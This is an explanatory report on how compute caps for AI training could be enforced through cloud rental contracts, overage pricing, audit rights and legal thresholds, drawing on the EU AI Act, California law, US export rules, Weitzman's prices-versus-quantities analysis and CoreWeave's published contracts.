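# Enforcing Limits on AI Compute Through Cloud Contracts and Pricing

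## What a compute cap is and which contract terms could enforce it

A compute cap is a limit, set by contract or by law, on the computing power that someone may use or supply. "Compute" means computing power, and in AI mainly that of the specialised chips on which companies train and run models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Many developers do not own all the chips they need, so they rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The rental contracts already fix how many chips the customer gets, for how long and at what price, so they are an obvious place to put a cap, which the cloud company could enforce.

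### Why limit compute at all

The case for limiting compute rather than data or algorithms is that compute is physical. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. A supplier can give chips to one customer and withhold them from another, which is much harder to do with a published algorithm. Chips and their use are also easy to measure, and very few companies make the chips or run the data centres that house them. Withholding is easier still when chips are rented, because a cloud company keeps them in its own building and can cut off a customer's access, while a company that has sold its chips must rely on the buyer's promises.

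Compute is an unstable proxy for what a model can do, though. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows more capable models each year. Some specialised models also need little compute. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than any human and took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. They think compute limits still suit the most capable general models, as long as more compute keeps producing better ones.

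People set these limits for different reasons, and who wants a limit kept depends on why it was set. The simplest reason is to control costs. A company that gives its engineers a monthly cloud budget is protecting its own money, and it may be glad they overspent if the extra work turns out to be worth it. Another reason is scarcity. A cloud company with more orders than chips, or a university with one cluster and forty research groups, rations its machines so that one user does not crowd out the rest. The supplier will defend that limit because its other customers complain when it is not enforced.

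A cap can also serve a safety or security rule. A government may not want a rival country's companies to train advanced models on its chips, or it may want to keep training runs below a size it considers dangerous. A breach then harms people outside the contract. The cloud company earns more when the customer uses more, and the customer gets its model, so neither has a commercial reason to stop. A charge for exceeding the limit may make things worse, since it pays the supplier for the breach. Heim and colleagues would reserve advance controls on compute for harms too large to compensate afterwards, and a fee paid to the cloud company does nothing for the victims of such harms.

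### The units, and why they do not convert

A compute cap needs a unit, and at least six are in use. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the work done in a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures hardware speed. Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of chip capacity, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A GPU-hour, the usual unit of cloud billing, is one AI chip rented for one hour. Companies that sell access to a finished model mostly bill in tokens, the word fragments in a model's input and output. A cap can also be set in dollars.

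TPP can describe one chip or a whole data centre. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, applied it to single chips in January 2026, when it opened case-by-case licensing to China for chips below 21,000 TPP. When a TPP limit applies to a data centre, the number of chips it allows depends on how powerful each chip is. A US rule of November 2026 set a limit of 12 million TPP, which is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

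The first of those counts puts an H100 at about 16,000 TPP, which at 16 bits means a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. No real job reaches the peak. The share that it does reach is its utilisation, and the work done is the number of chips times peak speed times utilisation times the seconds elapsed. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour and runs one of three jobs on them:

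| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 30 days | 30 days | 290 days |
| Utilisation | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Capacity | 16 million TPP | 16 million TPP | 16 million TPP |
| GPU-hours | 720,000 | 720,000 | 6.96 million |
| Bill | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | $20.9 million |
| Work done | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

Jobs A and B have identical invoices, but A does twice as much computation because its code keeps the chips busier. C uses the same hardware as A and does nearly ten times as much computation. A limit of one million GPU-hours would stop C but allow a job on newer chips that do several times as much per hour.

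Token counts are no better as a proxy for compute. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for each of its parameters (its adjustable numbers). So 10^24 FLOP is enough to generate about 5 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model, or about 50 trillion with a 10-billion-parameter model.

Legislators have run into the same problem with dollars. California's SB 1047, a safety bill of 2024, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud compute, as the California State Assembly set out in its analysis of the bill. On the assumptions in the table, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours. It costs over $200 million at $3 an hour, and less than $100 million at any price below about $1.44. A fall in rental prices could have taken the very same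 run outside the law. (Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.)

### What exactly the cap limits

Job C also shows the difference between a cap on capacity at any moment and a cap on total work. A developer held to 1,000 H100s can still complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, but it takes 290 days. That delay may be enough in practice, since a developer whose rivals finish in two months has little reason to start. A cap on total work applies however long the run takes, so enforcing it requires a running count over months, possibly across several suppliers.

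A compute cap also needs to define what counts as one training run. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's current frontier AI law as reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Without a clause like that, a developer could stop just short of the limit, call the model finished and continue training it under another name.

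A compute cap can apply to training, use, or both. If it covers only training, the developer can still run the finished model for a billion people. A cap on use, such as a monthly allowance of tokens, doesn't limit training. A cap on chips limits both unless the contract separates them, which works only if someone can tell them apart. Outsiders often can. Heim and colleagues note that chips serving customers need constant internet traffic, while training usually reads data stored on site. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder because the model spends much of its training producing answers for a grader to score, which is effectively inference.

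### The parties and the contract tools

A chip seller such as Nvidia sells hardware to a cloud provider, which rents it to an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer uses it to train and run models, and end users pay the developer for access. The regulator usually signs none of these contracts, so it has to work through the companies that do.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act for the regulator, much as banks and airlines already do, by checking who their customers are, keeping records and refusing service to those who break the rules. Providers already hold much of the necessary information because they need it for billing. When one company is both developer and cloud provider, as Google is, there is no separate party to enforce a contract, so the paper proposes applying the same legal duties to the company's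 internal use.

Four contract terms could enforce a compute cap. A reserved-capacity limit sets aside a fixed number of chips for one customer for a fixed period, and the customer gets no more without a new agreement. These agreements are often take-or-pay, meaning that the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips, which encourages it to use them all. An overage charge is the price of use beyond an agreed allowance. Metering is the supplier's count of what the customer uses, in the unit the contract specifies. An audit right lets one party, or an outsider acting for it, inspect the other's records to check the count or find out what the chips were used for.

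These terms differ in what happens at the limit. A hard cap stops or slows service, while a soft cap triggers a warning or an overage charge and lets service continue. A plan with 10,000 GPU-hours a month could use either kind. It might cut jobs off at 10,000, or it might send a warning at 8,000 and charge extra for everything above the allowance. Reserved capacity is a hard cap with that one supplier, because the customer can't get more chips from it, though they may find some elsewhere.

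A cap on total computation can't be enforced without metering and audits, because nothing physical happens when a training run passes 10^25 operations. Metering and audits don't limit compute by themselves, so someone also has to act on the count.

### Legal thresholds that trigger duties

The best-known compute figures in AI law trigger legal duties rather than cap compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which places it in a class with "systemic risk". The developer may continue training but must notify the European Commission and assess and mitigate the risks. It may also contest the classification, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines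 for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The duties at that level are lighter, such as documentation and a copyright policy.

The duty to notify can begin before training does. Developers have two weeks to notify from when they meet the threshold or can expect to meet it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The duty can start this early because companies must allocate compute for large runs well in advance. A signed reservation for chips could therefore be among the first evidence that a developer will cross the threshold.

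The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25 and requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

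The EU began enforcing the AI Act's rules on AI models on 2 August 2026. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market. That power comes close to a ban, but a developer that meets its duties can train past the 10^25 FLOP threshold without breaking any rule by doing so.

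California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory rules, but these are not yet law.

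Limits that prohibit an activity are rarer. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence, worldwide, to export advanced chips or the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The rule restricted the supply of chips directly, but its 10^26 threshold applied only to exporting a finished model and did not stop anyone from training one. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The replacement rule extends the control to renting out the use of chips. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

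Under the EU and California thresholds, a developer needs a reliable count of its own training compute, but its cloud provider can keep selling to it. The US rule requires a supplier without a licence to refuse the sale, whatever the customer offers to pay.

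## When an overage price stops a user and when it does not

Under a contract with an overage charge, a customer will exceed the limit whenever the extra compute is worth more to it than the charge. The charge therefore works as a cap only if it is higher than that value, which usually nobody but the customer knows.

### The break-even price

Suppose a developer has used up its allowance of 1 million GPU-hours at $2.50 each and wants 2 million more for a training run that it expects to be worth $50 million. At an overage price of $5, the extra hours cost $10 million, so the developer expects to come out $40 million ahead. The run is worth $25 per extra hour, so only an overage price above $25 would stop it. The ordinary rate and the amount already paid for the allowance don't affect the decision. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer can't recover that money even if it cancels the run.

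The break-even price can rise a lot during a run. Suppose the developer reaches its limit when the run is 90% complete, with 200,000 hours to go. An unfinished model is worth little, so those last hours bring in nearly the whole $50 million, or up to $250 each. A price that would have kept the developer from starting can therefore be too low to stop it from finishing. An overage price of $30 will also fail to stop the run if another cloud company rents the same chips for $3, because the developer will move the run there. That is fine for a supplier that wanted its machines back, but it doesn't help a government that didn't want the model trained.

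All of this assumes that the provider counts and bills every hour above the allowance. Now suppose the developer hides the extra use, perhaps by spreading it over accounts in other names, and the provider finds out with probability 0.2. On average the developer pays only a fifth of any penalty, so the penalty has to exceed $25 ÷ 0.2 = $125 an hour, or $250 million for the run. (If the developer also pays the ordinary $2.50 for the hidden hours, the figure falls to $112.50.)

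Raising the chance of detection deters users in the same way as raising the penalty. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated both as public choices, with spending on police and courts determining the first and sentencing the second. If the provider catches four cases in five, just over $31 an hour is enough. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that red-light running fell sharply when either the fine or the chance of being caught went up. But a penalty can't take more than the offender has. If the chance of detection is one in five, a start-up with $60 million in the bank faces an expected loss of at most $12 million, against a gain of $50 million, however large the contractual penalty.

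A $125 million penalty stops this developer, but an economist wouldn't necessarily recommend it. Friedman (1981) quotes a rule from the legal scholar Richard Posner, which sets the penalty at the social cost of the act divided by the probability of punishment. If the run does $10 million of damage to other people and the chance of punishment is one in five, Posner's penalty is $50 million. The developer then expects to pay $10 million and goes ahead. On Posner's view it should, because the run is worth more than the damage. So a charge meant to make users pay for the damage they cause can be much lower than one meant to stop them. To set the higher charge, someone has to guess what the extra compute is worth to the user who values it most.

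### What the provider earns from overage

The provider in this example has no financial reason to charge more than $25. Suppose each hour costs it $2 to supply. Its profit on the extra hours is $6 million at a price of $5, $44 million at $24, and nothing at $26, because the developer cancels the run. The most profitable price is just below the one that would enforce the cap, and competition from other suppliers lowers the price further.

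The same provider usually does the metering, and it has little reason to look hard for hidden use when the hidden accounts also pay their bills. It has more reason to look when its data centres are full and the overrun delays a customer who pays more, or when the law holds it responsible for what its customers do. Sending the surcharge to a regulator or a charity helps somewhat, but the provider still profits from every hour above the limit if it keeps the ordinary $2.50.

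### When a price does better than a fixed limit

For many caps, though, letting users go over at a price is the right policy. Suppose two research groups at a company have the same allowance, and one has leftover work worth $3 an hour to the company while the other has a project worth $30. A hard cap stops both groups, but an overage price of $5 stops only the first, and no committee has to compare their projects. If a group keeps paying $5, its managers know the hours are worth at least that to it, and if enough groups do, the company knows it should rent more chips. With a hard cap, managers learn only that people reached the limit. Overage pricing also lets an urgent job go ahead today without a new contract.

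Economists tend to like prices for reasons like these, though Weitzman argued in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that they had little basis for a general preference. A regulator that knew everything could get the same result by ordering the right amount or by setting the price that leads people to choose it. The two methods differ only when the regulator is uncertain. A regulator that fixes the quantity doesn't know what compliance will cost, and one that fixes the price doesn't know how much people will use.

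For example, suppose a developer's first extra GPU-hour is worth either $50 or $70 to it, with equal probability, and each further million hours lowers the value of the next hour by $10. The regulator doesn't know which value is correct. It can charge $40 an hour, or it can fix extra use at 2 million hours, the same as the average use at a $40 price. The best amount of extra use depends on how much each extra hour harms others. That harm might be a constant $40, or it might start at zero and rise by $20 with each million hours.

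| Extra GPU-hours | Low value to developer | High value to developer |
|---|---|---|
| Use at a price of $40 | 1 million | 3 million |
| Use under a fixed limit | 2 million | 2 million |
| Best amount if harm is a steady $40 an hour | 1 million | 3 million |
| Best amount if harm rises with use | 1.67 million | 2.33 million |

When harm is steady, the price produces exactly the right result in both cases, and the fixed limit produces the wrong one in both. The fixed limit comes much closer to the right result when harm is rising.

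Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

He writes the formula for a good that society wants more of. For pollution that good is clean air, and for a compute cap it is unused compute. C is what the developer loses by holding back, and B is the harm that other people avoid. C″ measures how quickly the cost of each further hour given up rises. B″ measures how quickly the benefit of each further hour changes, and it is zero or negative. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost. In the example, σ² is 100 and C″ is 10. The price is better by $5 million when harm is steady (B″ = 0) and worse by $5 million when harm rises (B″ = −20). In general, a fixed quantity is better when the marginal benefit changes faster than the marginal cost.

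A cap that exists to control spending is close to the steady case, because the damage from one more hour is the bill for that hour, which is about the same for the thousandth hour as for the millionth. The company should charge its teams what the hour costs and let them decide whether to use it. The case for a price also grows with the number of independent users, because a single price leads those who lose least by cutting back to cut back most. Weitzman noticed, however, that companies almost always allocated resources internally by instruction. Ford and General Motors had tried internal prices and given them up.

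The opposite holds for a cap meant to prevent a harm that sets in sharply at some level. Weitzman's examples are the level of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. A small error there does great damage, and he thought it was not worthwhile to "fool around" with prices. He also thought that prices can go disastrously wrong in more situations than quantity limits can. One is when the cost of holding back is nearly the same for every hour, since a small error in the price then causes a large error in the amount used. In the extreme case of the $50 million training run, the developer buys all 2 million hours at $24 an hour and none at $26.

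In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the harm favours neither a price nor a fixed quantity, unless the harm is linked to the cost of holding back. A fixed quantity gains an advantage if holding back costs a developer most when it would do the most good. This seems quite likely for AI, where an unusually capable model may be both more profitable and more dangerous. Developers would then pay the price and go ahead with the runs that most worry the regulator.

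Nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach the point of danger. Suppose a disaster costing $100 billion lies somewhere in the next 100 million GPU-hours, with every point equally likely. The expected harm is then $1,000 per GPU-hour, and because it is constant, a price should work well by Weitzman's rule. But that price would have to be $1,000 per GPU-hour, hundreds of times what a chip rents for, and hardly any developer would pay it. When the stakes are that high, the choice between a price and a prohibition matters less than whether anyone would charge such a price.

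Weitzman mentions two practical drawbacks of prices. They require measuring use continuously, and a regulator may find it much easier to check whether someone has passed a given level. If an agency can adjust prices while a legislature has to set quantities, prices are also more flexible but more exposed to special interests. A cloud company or a large developer would have good reason to lobby for a lower overage price.

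### A limit that gives way at a price

A regulator can also combine the two instruments. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) describes how to do this for pollution. The regulator issues a fixed number of permits, which firms can trade. A firm that pollutes more than its permits allow pays a charge on every excess unit, and a firm with permits left over receives a smaller payment for each one. The charge sets a ceiling on the price of permits, since no firm will pay more for a permit than the charge it avoids. The payment sets a floor, since no firm will sell a permit for less than it would receive for leaving it unused.

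In the rising-harm example above, suppose the developer gets permits for 2 million extra hours, pays $47 for each hour beyond them, and receives $33 for each permit it doesn't use. It will use 2.3 million hours if compute is worth a lot to it and 1.7 million if not, very close to the best amounts of 2.33 and 1.67 million. These prices let the developer exceed its permits when the regulator has badly misjudged its needs, but only by a limited amount.

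Cloud allowances with overage charges and AI subscriptions that sell extra use apply half of this scheme, since they charge for extra use but usually don't pay customers for what they leave unused. Whether the charge stops a user depends on how high it is. In the example, the developer exceeds the allowance immediately at a charge of $5, whichever value it has, and never exceeds it at $60, so the higher charge works as a hard cap. A contract could also charge for a band of extra use and refuse service above it, which keeps some flexibility while still limiting total use.

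The charge can also rise with use. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, found that the best schedule is steeper when the regulator is less sure of the overall cost of cutting back, and flatter when it can see that firms differ. They also note that the more elaborate schemes in this literature are rarely used.

### When a fine becomes a price

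A small charge may change how people regard the limit itself, as well as adding to their costs. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) offers well-known evidence from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, observed for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the study only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four announced nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

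Before the fine, the six centres each averaged 8 late pick-ups a week. They averaged about 16 while it was in force and nearly 19 in the four weeks after they removed it. Over the same periods, the four centres without a fine averaged 10, then about 9, then about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The contract with parents gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that the worst outcome was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after it was removed. Or perhaps parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness that they shouldn't exploit, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The service was cheap, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced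 lateness.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted in Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, looked into how the researchers had collected the study's data. He complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to speak to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) then repeated the experiment over 18 weeks in ten centres, with records for each family and managers who had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again where there was a fine, mostly among families who had often been late before, and rose further when the fine ended. The second study answers part of the criticism, but the same team ran it, using the same fine in a similar setting.

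A laboratory test, *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), gave a more mixed result. Participants received payment in advance for a task and could walk away from it, which left a partner with extra work. Depending on their group, those who walked away paid nothing, paid the partner a small sum, or paid the partner in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but people who cared about others broke the contract more often when they could pay for it, while selfish people broke it less often. When the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, people who cared about others kept to the contract more, apparently because they no longer saw the payment as compensation that made the breach acceptable.

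The timing of the charge may matter too. In the *Fee vs Fine* experiment, people could take money they were not supposed to take. A fee paid beforehand reduced the total taken, while a fine of the same size afterwards had no significant effect overall.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a company buying compute. Purchasing staff probably feel less guilt than a late parent and behave more like the selfish players, whom a charge does deter. The explanation based on information applies better. A customer whose contract forbids excess use, without naming a consequence, may worry about losing its account or its place in the queue for new chips. If the provider then publishes an overage price of $5, the customer no longer has reason to worry. The provider's interest in selling more is one reason to send the money to someone else, and Kornhauser and colleagues' result gives a second.

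### The legal limit on punitive prices

Courts in the United States and England may refuse to enforce the $125 an hour if it is written into a contract to make a cap hold. In American law, the parties may agree in advance on the damages for a breach (liquidated damages), but the amount must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large sum is a penalty, and courts will not enforce it. The standard American statement of this rule is section 356 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that many state courts have adopted, as the International Franchise Association (2026) notes.

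An overage price on a compute cap is hard to justify to a court that compares the price with the loss from the breach. The provider may lose nothing from 2 million extra hours, since it sold them at a profit. The people whom the cap protects are not parties to the contract, so their losses are hard to count. Multiplying the price by five because only one breach in five is detected also looks punitive to such a court.

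English law is more permissive. In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the seller of a large advertising business had agreed to lose the last two instalments of the price if he broke his promise not to compete with it. He competed, and the court let the buyer keep the money. Under the court's test, a clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. That interest can go beyond compensation. When well-advised companies of similar strength negotiate a contract, the court strongly presumes that they are the best judges of what is legitimate. A cloud provider could cite, as its legitimate interest, the customers waiting for its chips or an export licence it would lose by breaking the conditions.

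In a case decided in the same judgment, a driver overstayed a two-hour limit in a shopping-centre car park by almost an hour and contested the £85 charge. The UK Supreme Court upheld the charge because it kept spaces free for other shoppers. The court also accepted that ParkingEye, the company that ran the scheme, had a legitimate interest in the income, which covered its costs and gave it a profit. ParkingEye therefore depended on some drivers overstaying, just as a provider that relies on overage revenue depends on some users exceeding their limits.

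Both versions of the rule apply to breaches of contract. If the contract forbids use above 1 million hours and sets a charge of $125 for each hour over, the charge is a remedy for breach and a court can strike it down. If the contract instead allows the customer to use more hours at $125 each, using them is not a breach. The English judges called the duty to pay in such a case a conditional primary obligation, which cannot be a penalty, although courts look at the substance of a clause and not just its label. English courts had already treated charges for unauthorised overdrafts this way. In 2012, Australia's High Court took the opposite view of similar bank charges and extended the rule to some charges that involve no breach, so careful drafting helps less there.

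American courts make a similar distinction under their own test. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Minnick v. Clearwire US LLC* (2012), internet customers challenged a fee of up to $220 for leaving a contract early. The court upheld the fee as the price of an alternative way to perform the contract. Customers had a "real option" when they signed, and paying the fee was reasonably equivalent in value to staying. The court distinguished a California case in which the phone company Sprint had itself cut off 80% of the customers it charged, leaving them no choice. An overage price of $5 passes this test easily. A price of $125 for an hour that rents elsewhere for $3 might not, because it looks designed to stop anyone from going over.

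A court is most likely to uphold a high overage charge when the contract offers the extra compute for sale, but then any customer willing to pay is entitled to exceed the cap. If the contract forbids the extra compute, exceeding the cap is a breach, but a court may reduce the charge to the provider's actual loss, which may be close to zero. A legislature can avoid this problem by setting a fine by statute, because the rule against penalties applies only to contracts. The provider can also avoid it by keeping the right to stop service at the limit, so the cap doesn't depend on collecting money.

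## Reserved capacity in deals between cloud companies and AI developers

Large AI developers rent much of their compute through contracts that reserve a set number of chips for several years. These contracts specify a price and make it expensive to leave early. The reserved quantity is the minimum the customer must pay for, not a cap, and the published contracts let the customer buy more.

Most of what outsiders know about these terms comes from CoreWeave, a US cloud company that specialises in AI chips. It went public in March 2025 and has submitted its OpenAI and Meta agreements to the US securities regulator. CoreWeave reports in its *2025 Annual Report* that nine of the ten leading model developers are among its users, so its terms matter to much of the industry. The bigger cloud companies may well use different terms.

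### What the contracts contain

A master agreement sets the general rules, and a separate order form for each purchase lists the chips, the dates and the price. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreements* with Meta (December 2023) and OpenAI (May 2025) are public, apart from some blacked-out passages. The order forms are confidential, so outsiders usually learn the total value of a deal but not how many chips it covers.

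Both customers reserve "the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration", so CoreWeave can't lend those chips to anyone else while they're idle. CoreWeave may replace OpenAI's equipment with something equivalent, but it needs OpenAI's written consent to change the technical specifications. This protects OpenAI from slower chips, but the two companies could still agree on faster ones, and the same number of chips would then do more work.

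According to its *Prospectus* of March 2025, CoreWeave generally orders hardware only when a customer signs a contract, and installing it takes about three months. The contract starts on a fixed date or when the chips are ready. If some chips are ready early, the customer can rent them by the hour at the contract price. Chips can also be late. In November 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that a company building data centres for it was behind schedule. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave changed the delivery schedule and extended the end date of the customer's contract, which preserved the contract's total value.

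Contracts run from one to six years, and the average length rose from four years to five during 2025. The price per GPU-hour is usually fixed for the whole term, and CoreWeave bills each month for the hours reserved, whether or not the customer used them. Customers also pay an average of 15% to 25% of the total in advance, which CoreWeave usually credits against the bills for the final months.

Neither agreement, as published, lets the customer terminate just because it no longer wants the chips. Either side can terminate if the other commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it in time, or becomes insolvent. If Meta is at fault, it owes "the balance of all remaining fees", minus what CoreWeave earns by selling the servers or passing them to someone else. The deduction keeps the sum close to CoreWeave's actual loss, so an American court is less likely to strike it down as a penalty. OpenAI's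 agreement has a similar deduction and requires CoreWeave to use its best efforts to find another customer.

Neither customer may rent out its chips without CoreWeave's agreement. But OpenAI may use them to serve its own customers, so selling access to a model doesn't count as resale.

CoreWeave has little power to stop OpenAI from using the chips. It may suspend service for nonpayment, agreed maintenance, or events beyond anyone's control, or when a law-enforcement order, an injunction or a binding demand from its regulator requires it. If OpenAI uses the chips unlawfully or violates CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave can make it cover any resulting third-party claims, but "shall not have the right to terminate" the contract for such use. A compute limit in the acceptable-use policy would therefore have little force, because OpenAI could exceed it and keep the chips. Meta accepted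 stricter terms, under which violating the policy is a breach of contract and a serious breach can end the deal.

### Commitments with no upper limit

CoreWeave defines take-or-pay as a commitment to pay for "a minimum specified amount of services or usage". The definition sets no maximum. Under CoreWeave's agreement with Meta, any on-demand use is added to the next monthly bill at the current on-demand rate, which CoreWeave can change at any time. This works as an overage charge, but without a surcharge to discourage use. Most of CoreWeave's on-demand revenue before 2025 came from customers with reservations who wanted more chips for a short peak. Some contracts also include an option to buy more capacity or extend the term.

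Customers have bought much more capacity than they first reserved. Of CoreWeave's five largest customers at the end of 2024, three had signed for more within a year of their first purchase. Together, those three added about $7.8 billion, roughly four times the value of their initial contracts.

OpenAI did the same a little later. In March 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a first contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. In May, OpenAI agreed to pay up to $4 billion more through 2029 (Ludlow, 2025, *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal*). In September it added up to $6.5 billion through May 2031. This brought the maximum total to $22.4 billion, nearly double the first contract, in about six months. The maximum in each contract didn't prevent OpenAI from ordering more. The contracts probably say "up to" because a customer doesn't pay for capacity that CoreWeave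 fails to deliver.

In a September 2025 order form, Meta committed to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion through December 2031. Anthropic signed a multiyear deal with CoreWeave in April 2026, which the company's chief executive, Michael Intrator, called a "multibillion-dollar contract", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). By the end of September 2026, CoreWeave's customers had committed to about $132.5 billion of future purchases, more than twice the figure of a year earlier. In its results for that quarter, CoreWeave (2026) again listed OpenAI among the customers that had expanded their business with it.

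All of these deals are small compared with OpenAI's commitment, announced in October 2025, to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud (OpenAI, 2025). The commitment is in dollars, so OpenAI has to buy more compute if prices fall. If it spent the full amount on chips at $2.50 an hour, it would get 100 billion GPU-hours, enough to run about 11 million chips for a year. At $2 an hour, it would get 125 billion. The only compute limit in the announcement applies to certain training runs by Microsoft, not to OpenAI's purchases.

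The companies have since amended their agreement. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's announcement gives no new figure for the purchase commitment.

### Why customers use everything they have reserved

A developer that reserved 10,000 GPUs for a year at $2.50 per GPU-hour would owe $219 million for 87.6 million GPU-hours, whatever it did with them.

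| Share of reserved hours used | Annual bill | Cost per used hour | Cost of one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $219 million | $6.25 | Nothing |
| 60% | $219 million | $4.17 | Nothing |
| 80% | $219 million | $3.13 | Nothing |
| 100% | $219 million | $2.50 | The on-demand price, if chips are available |

(The share of hours used is not the same as utilisation, the share of peak speed.)

At 60% use, the developer has 35 million idle hours. An experiment worth 50 cents an hour would not justify renting chips at $2.50 an hour, but it is worth running on chips the developer has already paid for. So the contract encourages the developer to use all the reserved hours, on work of less and less value.

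Take-or-pay is a problem for any cap set below the reservation, because the developer pays for its reserved hours whether or not it uses them. If a rule held the developer to 60% of those hours, the developer would still pay $87.6 million for time it was not allowed to use. A developer that paid by the hour would save that money by staying within the limit. Take-or-pay removes this saving, which was the developer's only financial reason to comply.

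The ban on resale makes this worse. If the developer could rent out its spare hours for $3 each, using one for an experiment worth 50 cents would cost it $3 in lost income, so it would run fewer such experiments. But unrestricted resale would also let a company that had reached its own cap rent chips from a developer with some to spare. The ban prevents that, although CoreWeave can waive it.

### Scarcity as a ceiling

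A reservation still sets a hard cap on the compute a developer can get from one supplier, and the supplier can enforce it without measuring usage or going to court. If the 10,000 chips in the example are Nvidia H100s and every job reaches 40% utilisation, they can perform at most about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year.

The ceiling is quite high, though, and it rises with time. One year on 10,000 H100s is enough to pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations. At 60% use, the developer would stay below the threshold, at about 7.6 × 10^25, but it would cross it by extending one long training run into the idle hours. Over a five-year contract, the same chips could do more than 6 × 10^26 operations.

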